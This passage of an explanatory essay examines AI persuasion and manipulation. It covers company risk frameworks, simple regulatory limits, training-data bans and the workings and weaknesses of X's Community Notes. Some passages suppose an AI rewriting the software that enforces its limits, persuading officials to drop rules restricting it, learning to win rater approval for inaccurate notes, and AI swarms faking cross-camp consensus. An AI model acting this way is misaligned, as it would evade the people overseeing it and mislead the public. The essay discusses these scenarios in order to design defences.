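One critic told Fortune (2025) that the decision was a mistake because models were becoming so persuasive. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI found it reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer risk than a weapons attack. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion on its secondary list of dangers to research.

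Experiments since then support OpenAI's position on severity but, if anything, contradict its position on measurement. Researchers can measure short-term persuasion quite precisely with a few thousand volunteers. But most of the effect on attitudes fades within months, and nobody has linked it to anything like thousands of deaths. The fifth criterion is harder to judge, because an election result usually stands even if voters later change their minds.

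European rules have since put manipulation back on OpenAI's list of risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It defines three tiers of increasing danger for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and still prefers to monitor its products after release.

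Monitoring suits influence operations, where the same people use many accounts and leave traces. It doesn't cover a model that someone runs on their own computer, and it relies on the company to report problems with its own chatbot. Google's approach is better here because a test before release can stop a dangerous model from reaching anyone. But neither company has said how many points of attitude change would be too many.

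### Simple rules that need no intelligent filter

Some limits don't require anyone to decide whether a message is manipulative. They differ in who has to obey them:

| Rule | Who has to obey | Who could enforce it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on message length and speed | Whoever runs the chatbot | An election or advertising regulator, by posing as a user | One experiment |
| Disclosure of the chatbot's aim | Whoever runs the chatbot | A regulator with the right to inspect its instructions | Experiments with live conversations |
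| Waiting period before a large decision | Banks, pension funds and sellers | Financial and consumer regulators | Inferred from how persuasion fades |
| Second person's approval | Banks and employers | Auditors and financial regulators | Inferred |

**Caps on length and speed.** Slowing AI to a debater's pace cut its effect from about 14 points to about 10. The experiment tested the cap on volunteers, so the effect of a law can only be inferred. A campaign could make up the loss by holding about 40% more conversations (14 / 10 = 1.4). The extra computing would cost little, but finding that many more willing voters would be harder. A cap on every chatbot would also make chatbots much less useful, so it makes most sense for those run by campaigns and sellers.

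**Disclosure.** Revealing the chatbot's purpose, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did, is the best-supported of the four rules, at least for political arguments. "Sponsored" labels had little effect in Salvi and colleagues' experiment with books. Disclosure places a duty on the persuader, but it works by improving the listener's judgment, so it is still a boost and is subject to any ceiling that boosts have.

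**Waiting periods.** Time alone would achieve little in a few days. About 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect fades at a steady rate, the share left after t days is:

0.4^(t/30)

That is 91% after three days and 65% after two weeks. People often forget faster at first, so the true figures may be lower. A short delay is therefore useful mainly because it gives people time to check the offer, but no experiment has tested whether people persuaded by an AI would check it.

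The same formula could be applied to elections. Several countries already restrict campaigning just before polling day. If campaigns had to switch off their chatbots for the last 30 days, at most about 40% of the effect of earlier conversations would remain by the vote. Voters would also lose any accurate information the chatbots gave them, and campaigns would reasonably complain if human canvassers could keep working.

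**A second person's approval.** Suppose a persuader can fool 30% of the people it talks to. If a decision needs two people and their errors are independent, it fools both only 9% of the time. If p is the chance of fooling each person and r is the correlation between their errors, the chance of fooling both is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p at 30% and r at 0.5, this gives 19.5%. With r at 1, the second person adds nothing. The politician might need a colleague's agreement to dismiss the aide, for example, but the rule would fail if the colleague consulted the same AI or signed without looking. It can't apply to votes, because nobody should have to get their vote approved.

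### Keeping human weaknesses out of the training data

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (November 2025), the law professor Martin Skladany proposes a limit that applies even earlier. He wants lawmakers to stop developers from training AI on research in behavioural economics and neuroscience. Models would then not learn from such research about loss aversion (people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain), herd behaviour or how time pressure affects decisions. Skladany calls these bans "datarails", by analogy with the guardrails that restrict what a model may write.

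Skladany's main argument is that developers can't foresee every trick for getting around a guardrail, but they can inspect a dataset before they use it. Skladany dismisses the objection that retraining would be too difficult, saying it is expensive but possible. Governments could demand documentation and random samples of the data, and pay hackers to look for forbidden knowledge in finished models. Foreign developers would probably comply to keep access to the American market. Medical and educational tools could be exempt if developers isolated them from other systems.

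Skladany concedes that an AI might work out human weaknesses from ordinary writing, but thinks this is no reason to do nothing. The concession weakens the argument more than Skladany acknowledges, because novels, advertisements and forum arguments are full of flattery, fear and false urgency, and a model can learn to use these without reading a journal article that names them. Developers can also use records of what persuades people, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

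The most persuasive AI so far has relied on facts and evidence, which suggests that knowledge of psychological weaknesses explains little of AI's lead. It might explain more in sales or companionship, which political experiments don't cover.

The proposal to leave this research out of training data could also weaken defences against manipulation. A live monitor trained on research about loss aversion can show a user how an offer exploits it, and the people who design boosts draw on the same research. Nobody seems to have tested this trade-off. A developer could train two small models that differ only in whether their data included the research, then compare how well each persuades and how well each detects manipulation.

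### Criminals and misaligned AIs

The obvious objection to all these rules is that the most dangerous persuaders will ignore them. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of professional users, but the Commission does not count crime as personal. EU law therefore covers criminals, but it will not deter a fraudster in another country.

The law can still affect the fraudster's tools, because companies that offer AI systems must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse. Such precautions work for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers. Article 5 also covers freely available models when someone puts them on the market for a banned practice, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

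Waiting periods and second approvals don't have this weakness, because they rely on the bank to comply rather than the fraudster. A bank that holds every large first payment to a new recipient for three days doesn't need to know whether a person, a chatbot or a misaligned AI persuaded the customer. The fraudster can still coach the customer to wait, or to split the $40,000 into smaller payments. The bank can respond by adding up the payments to each recipient and having an employee who hasn't talked to the fraudster question the customer.

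A fine can't deter a misaligned AI, but it gives the company that built the AI a reason to test it. Some rules can also be enforced in ways that don't depend on the AI's cooperation. If a separate program releases a chatbot's messages one at a time, the chatbot can't send them faster than the program allows. A website can likewise display who runs a chatbot without relying on the chatbot to disclose it. These limits hold only while people control the software that enforces them, and an AI that does most of a company's programming might be able to change that software.

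A persuasive AI could also influence the people who make and enforce the rules. Officials deciding whether to keep a rule may consult the assistant it restricts, which could argue plausibly that the rule is outdated. Lawmakers could make this harder by requiring that any change to the rules be reviewed by human advisers who don't use that AI. They would have to adopt this requirement before they came to rely on the AI's advice.

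## Community Notes and judgment pooled across many people

A rule that two people must approve a large payment works because a persuader has to fool both of them. Community Notes, X's system for volunteers to correct posts, extends this idea to a crowd. Other volunteers rate each proposed note, and X shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. If a crowd judges better than its members, groups might resist persuaders that individuals can't, without anyone having to trust an AI filter.

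The system began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted versions of it.

### How X chooses which notes to show

At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be favourable, which one political camp could achieve alone if few others rated the note. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced the present method. It predicts the rating that person u will give note n:

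predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- i_u is how generous this rater is.
- i_n is how helpful the note is in general.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Raters don't report their politics. The system infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, by finding the values that best reproduce all the ratings. In practice, negative viewpoint values correspond to the political left and positive ones to the right. A note appears under the post if its intercept, i_n, is at least 0.40.

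Here is an invented example in which every rater has a viewpoint of either −0.5 or +0.5, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for all of them:

| | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Total | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 150 of 150 | 10 of 50 | 160 of 200 | 0.3 |

The average rating of note B is 1.0 on the left and 0.2 on the right, so its values have to satisfy:

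- 0.3 + i_n − 0.5 × f_n = 1.0
- 0.3 + i_n + 0.5 × f_n = 0.2

The solution is i_n = 0.3 and f_n = −0.8. Note B has twice as many helpful ratings as note A, and the same share of its ratings are helpful, but X would show only note A. The formula attributes much of the left's enthusiasm for note B to a shared viewpoint. The real system also pulls scores towards zero, especially for notes with few ratings, which would lower both scores a little without changing the result.

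The score measures agreement between camps rather than truth, so a note that repeated a mistake common to both could do well. X also models viewpoints on a single scale, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, so it can miss disagreements that don't follow the main political divide.

### Accurate notes that often come late or never

The notes seem to be accurate, at least on medicine. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Allen and colleagues found 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Medical claims often have authoritative sources, so notes on political subjects could be less accurate. Proposed notes are riskier. Columbia Journalism Review describes one that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots spread and led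 to a tweet by Senator Ted Cruz that was later deleted.

People also share a post less once they see a note under it. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, reports that in Twitter's randomised tests, users who saw notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or share the posts. Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received a note with combinations of similar posts that didn't, and found that reposts fell by 46% after the note appeared.

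But most people see the post before the note arrives. One analysis in the review found that notes took 15 hours on average, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. If sharing keeps pace with the audience, a note that cuts later reposts by 46% prevents only this share of the total:

0.20 × 0.46 = about 9%

This may be why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no significant overall effect on likes or retweets. Some notes also take much longer than is typical. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the median time from a post to its first helpful note was 15.3 hours, but the mean was 65.7 hours.

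Mohammadi and colleagues analysed all 1.6 million notes from the first four years of Community Notes and found that X had displayed only 8.3% of them. Only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever had one displayed. Some of the other posts didn't need a note, since contributors also write notes to argue that a post is fine.

Samples of posts that outside groups judged misleading better show what the system misses. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 209 of 283 misleading posts about the US elections (74%) displayed no accurate note, according to Fortune (2024). Before the 2026 midterms, the ratings company NewsGuard found none on 93.1% of false election claims, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). The samples differ too much to show that the system got worse, but it misses most election falsehoods.

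The scoring method is part of the reason. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed 1.9 million notes and data on politics in 13 countries. They conclude that a system requiring agreement between opposing camps will do too little about the subjects that divide them most.

Renee DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes an influencer who, in 2026, took screenshots of the Associated Press website while it was updating vote counts and presented the changing numbers as evidence of fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt. County records and the agency's own explanation contradicted the claim, and a federal prosecutor who looked into it found nothing. People and AI programs both proposed notes, but none won enough agreement to appear. A persuader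 could therefore try to avoid correction by choosing a subject on which people are already divided.

### AI writes the notes and people rate them

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, report that about a year later X was displaying 86% more notes each day. X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. Volunteers still do all the rating that decides which notes appear.

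In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer for three months. They used 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 10 points out of 100 higher than the human notes, but the difference was only about 1 point among right-leaning raters.

Even so, X displayed only 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

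For notes about health, *Better with Experience* (2026) found that the median wait for someone to write a note was 6 to 7 hours, and the median wait for a verdict was another 6 to 7. An AI that wrote every note instantly would remove only the first wait. A note effectively needs 10 ratings to appear, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer. The ceiling argument therefore applies to groups too. A group's limit is higher than one person's and rises as more volunteers join, but AI can produce new claims much faster than people can join.

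AI writers also create a new risk, because X trained one of its models on what raters had found helpful, and a model trained this way could learn to win approval for inaccurate notes. In the debate-training experiments on mathematics, a model that learned to satisfy a weaker judge won approval for wrong answers. There is no evidence that this has happened with Community Notes, and raters in Li and Bakker's experiment said the AI's notes used more neutral language and better sources. But raters who mostly check whether a note sounds neutral and cites a source could easily approve an inaccurate one.

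X also runs the six AI writers that dominate the program, DiResta reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). They use versions of Grok, whose political answers its developer has changed before. Raters can reject slanted notes, but they can approve only notes that have been proposed. People still cover some posts that the AI writers don't, since 30% of the posts with a displayed note in June 2026 had received proposals only from humans.

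Outside developers face obstacles that X doesn't. DiResta's bot often can't read state and local government websites because they block automated visitors, and it can't search posts on X unless its developers pay the company. It may therefore have to wait for a journalist to report what an election official has already published.

### Swarms that fake agreement

Community Notes treats agreement between different kinds of people as a sign that a note is good. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI could fake such agreement. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied styles, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

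Older networks of fake accounts tended to post near-identical messages, which made them easier to catch. A swarm campaigning against rent control could include accounts posing as a tenant, a builder and a retired teacher, each of which had chatted about football or gardening for months. If all three then opposed rent control for different reasons, other users would see what looked like independent agreement across political lines. Schroeder and colleagues argue that what people's peers seem to think changes their opinions more than evidence does.

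The scoring formula would discount a thousand fake accounts that all behaved like members of one camp, but it would be less effective if the accounts had imitated opposing camps. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that coordinated raters could sometimes make a poor note appear to have support from both sides. X has since added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors. If that score differs too much from the original, X doesn't show the note. This makes manipulation harder because the manipulator can't choose whom X will ask.

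Organised raters may already have interfered with Community Notes. Indicator reported a coordinated effort that appears to have removed notes from 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and other accounts linked to the Conservative Party. It is unclear who was behind it.

Full AI swarms are a more speculative danger. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that their components are emerging, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. Fake accounts can also fail to persuade. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues mention this but think AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held back human operators.

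They propose several defences and are open about the weaknesses:

| Defence | Purpose | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant monitoring for unusual coordination, with public audits | Finds accounts that act together without judging what they say | Swarms can learn to imitate real grassroots movements |
| Optional "AI shields" | Let users label, demote or hide posts that probably come from a swarm | Swarms can file false reports against their opponents |
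| Stronger proof that an account belongs to a person | Makes fake accounts expensive | Some people lack identification, dissidents need anonymity, and thieves can hijack verified accounts |
| Labelled counter-messages from defensive AI | Warn the communities that a swarm is targeting | A government could use them against dissent |
| No advertising revenue for swarm content, and audited counts of bot traffic | Make manipulation less profitable | Companies and politicians who benefit may resist |
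| An international "AI Influence Observatory" | Shares evidence of attacks across countries | Regulators still have to act on it |

They also suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms, giving researchers access to platform data, and warning the public in advance. They doubt that well-meaning swarms could outargue malicious ones, because honest operators can't impersonate people, and social networks often reward outrage.

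Proof of personhood looks most useful for pooled judgment, because a platform could require it only from raters. A dissident could still post anonymously while every rating came from a verified person. X already asks contributors for a verified phone number, a much weaker test because one person can have many numbers. Even strict verification wouldn't stop real people from rating as an AI tells them to.

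### Independent errors and public claims

Crowds can be wiser than their members because individual mistakes cancel out. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Correlated errors quickly reduce this advantage. By the formula for copies of an AI judge, n people whose errors have a correlation of r are worth this many independent opinions:

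n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the average correlation between raters' errors (r) is only 0.1, 100 raters are worth about 9 independent opinions, and even a million are worth no more than 10. Recruiting more raters helps much less than finding raters who get their information from different places.

Some features of Community Notes make raters' judgments less independent. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small group supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings. Contributors also gain standing when their ratings match a note's eventual status, and they need enough standing before they can write notes. This discourages careless rating but may encourage people to guess how others will rate.

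A persuader that reaches everyone is a more serious problem. Agreement between left and right is informative partly because the two sides usually hear different things. If both used the same AI assistant and it gave them the same false account of a housing policy, they might agree because they had been misled in the same way. The formula would then count their agreement as unusually good evidence. Verifying the raters wouldn't help, because the persuader wouldn't need fake accounts.

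Pooling judgment also requires a claim that many people can see. When a misleading post gets a million views, any viewer can challenge it, but a campaign's chatbot talks to each voter in private and can make a different set of 37 claims in each conversation. A voter who notices a false claim has no easy way to warn the next voter. Even if the conversations were public, a note that took 15 hours would appear long after a 14-minute conversation had ended.

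Crowds therefore offer the most protection against falsehoods that reach many people, circulate for days and don't split people along party lines. A fake cure or a doctored photograph of a shark on a flooded street fits this description better than a claim about election fraud. Nobody seems to have tested whether a crowd that discusses and rates an AI's arguments resists them better than the same people do alone. The evidence on Community Notes concerns posts, most of which weren't written to persuade a particular reader.

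### Community notes for everything

Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* proposes, among other tools, "community notes for everything". Potentially misleading content anywhere on the internet would come with context that a large proportion of readers find helpful. Readers would still see the original and decide what to make of it, so the tool would be closer to a live monitor than to a filter that blocks or rewrites content.

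Crowd-written notes might even work for private conversations if chatbots repeat the same claims to many people. For example, chatbots might tell many voters that rent control halted all building in a city. Once a crowd had approved a note about that claim, a program on each voter's phone could recognise the claim and display the note immediately, without sending the conversation to anyone. The note could also add what the chatbot left out, such as the cities where building continued.

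New claims would be the bottleneck. Suppose that chatbots hold a million political conversations a day, with 37 claims in each, and that one claim in a thousand is new:

1,000,000 × 37 × 0.001 = 37,000 new claims a day

At 10 ratings each, they would need 370,000 ratings a day. Community Notes collected about 127 million in its first four years, or roughly 87,000 a day, though the rate grew greatly over that time. Volunteers could focus on the claims that reach the most people, but a persuader could respond by varying its claims more. Raters who are split over rent control also might never approve the note.

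The program that matches notes to claims would be a narrow filter, so it would be fairly easy to test. Its developer could make it skip some approved notes but could not change what the notes said.

None of this would help the politician whose AI adviser lies about an aide, because strangers know nothing about the aide's loyalty.
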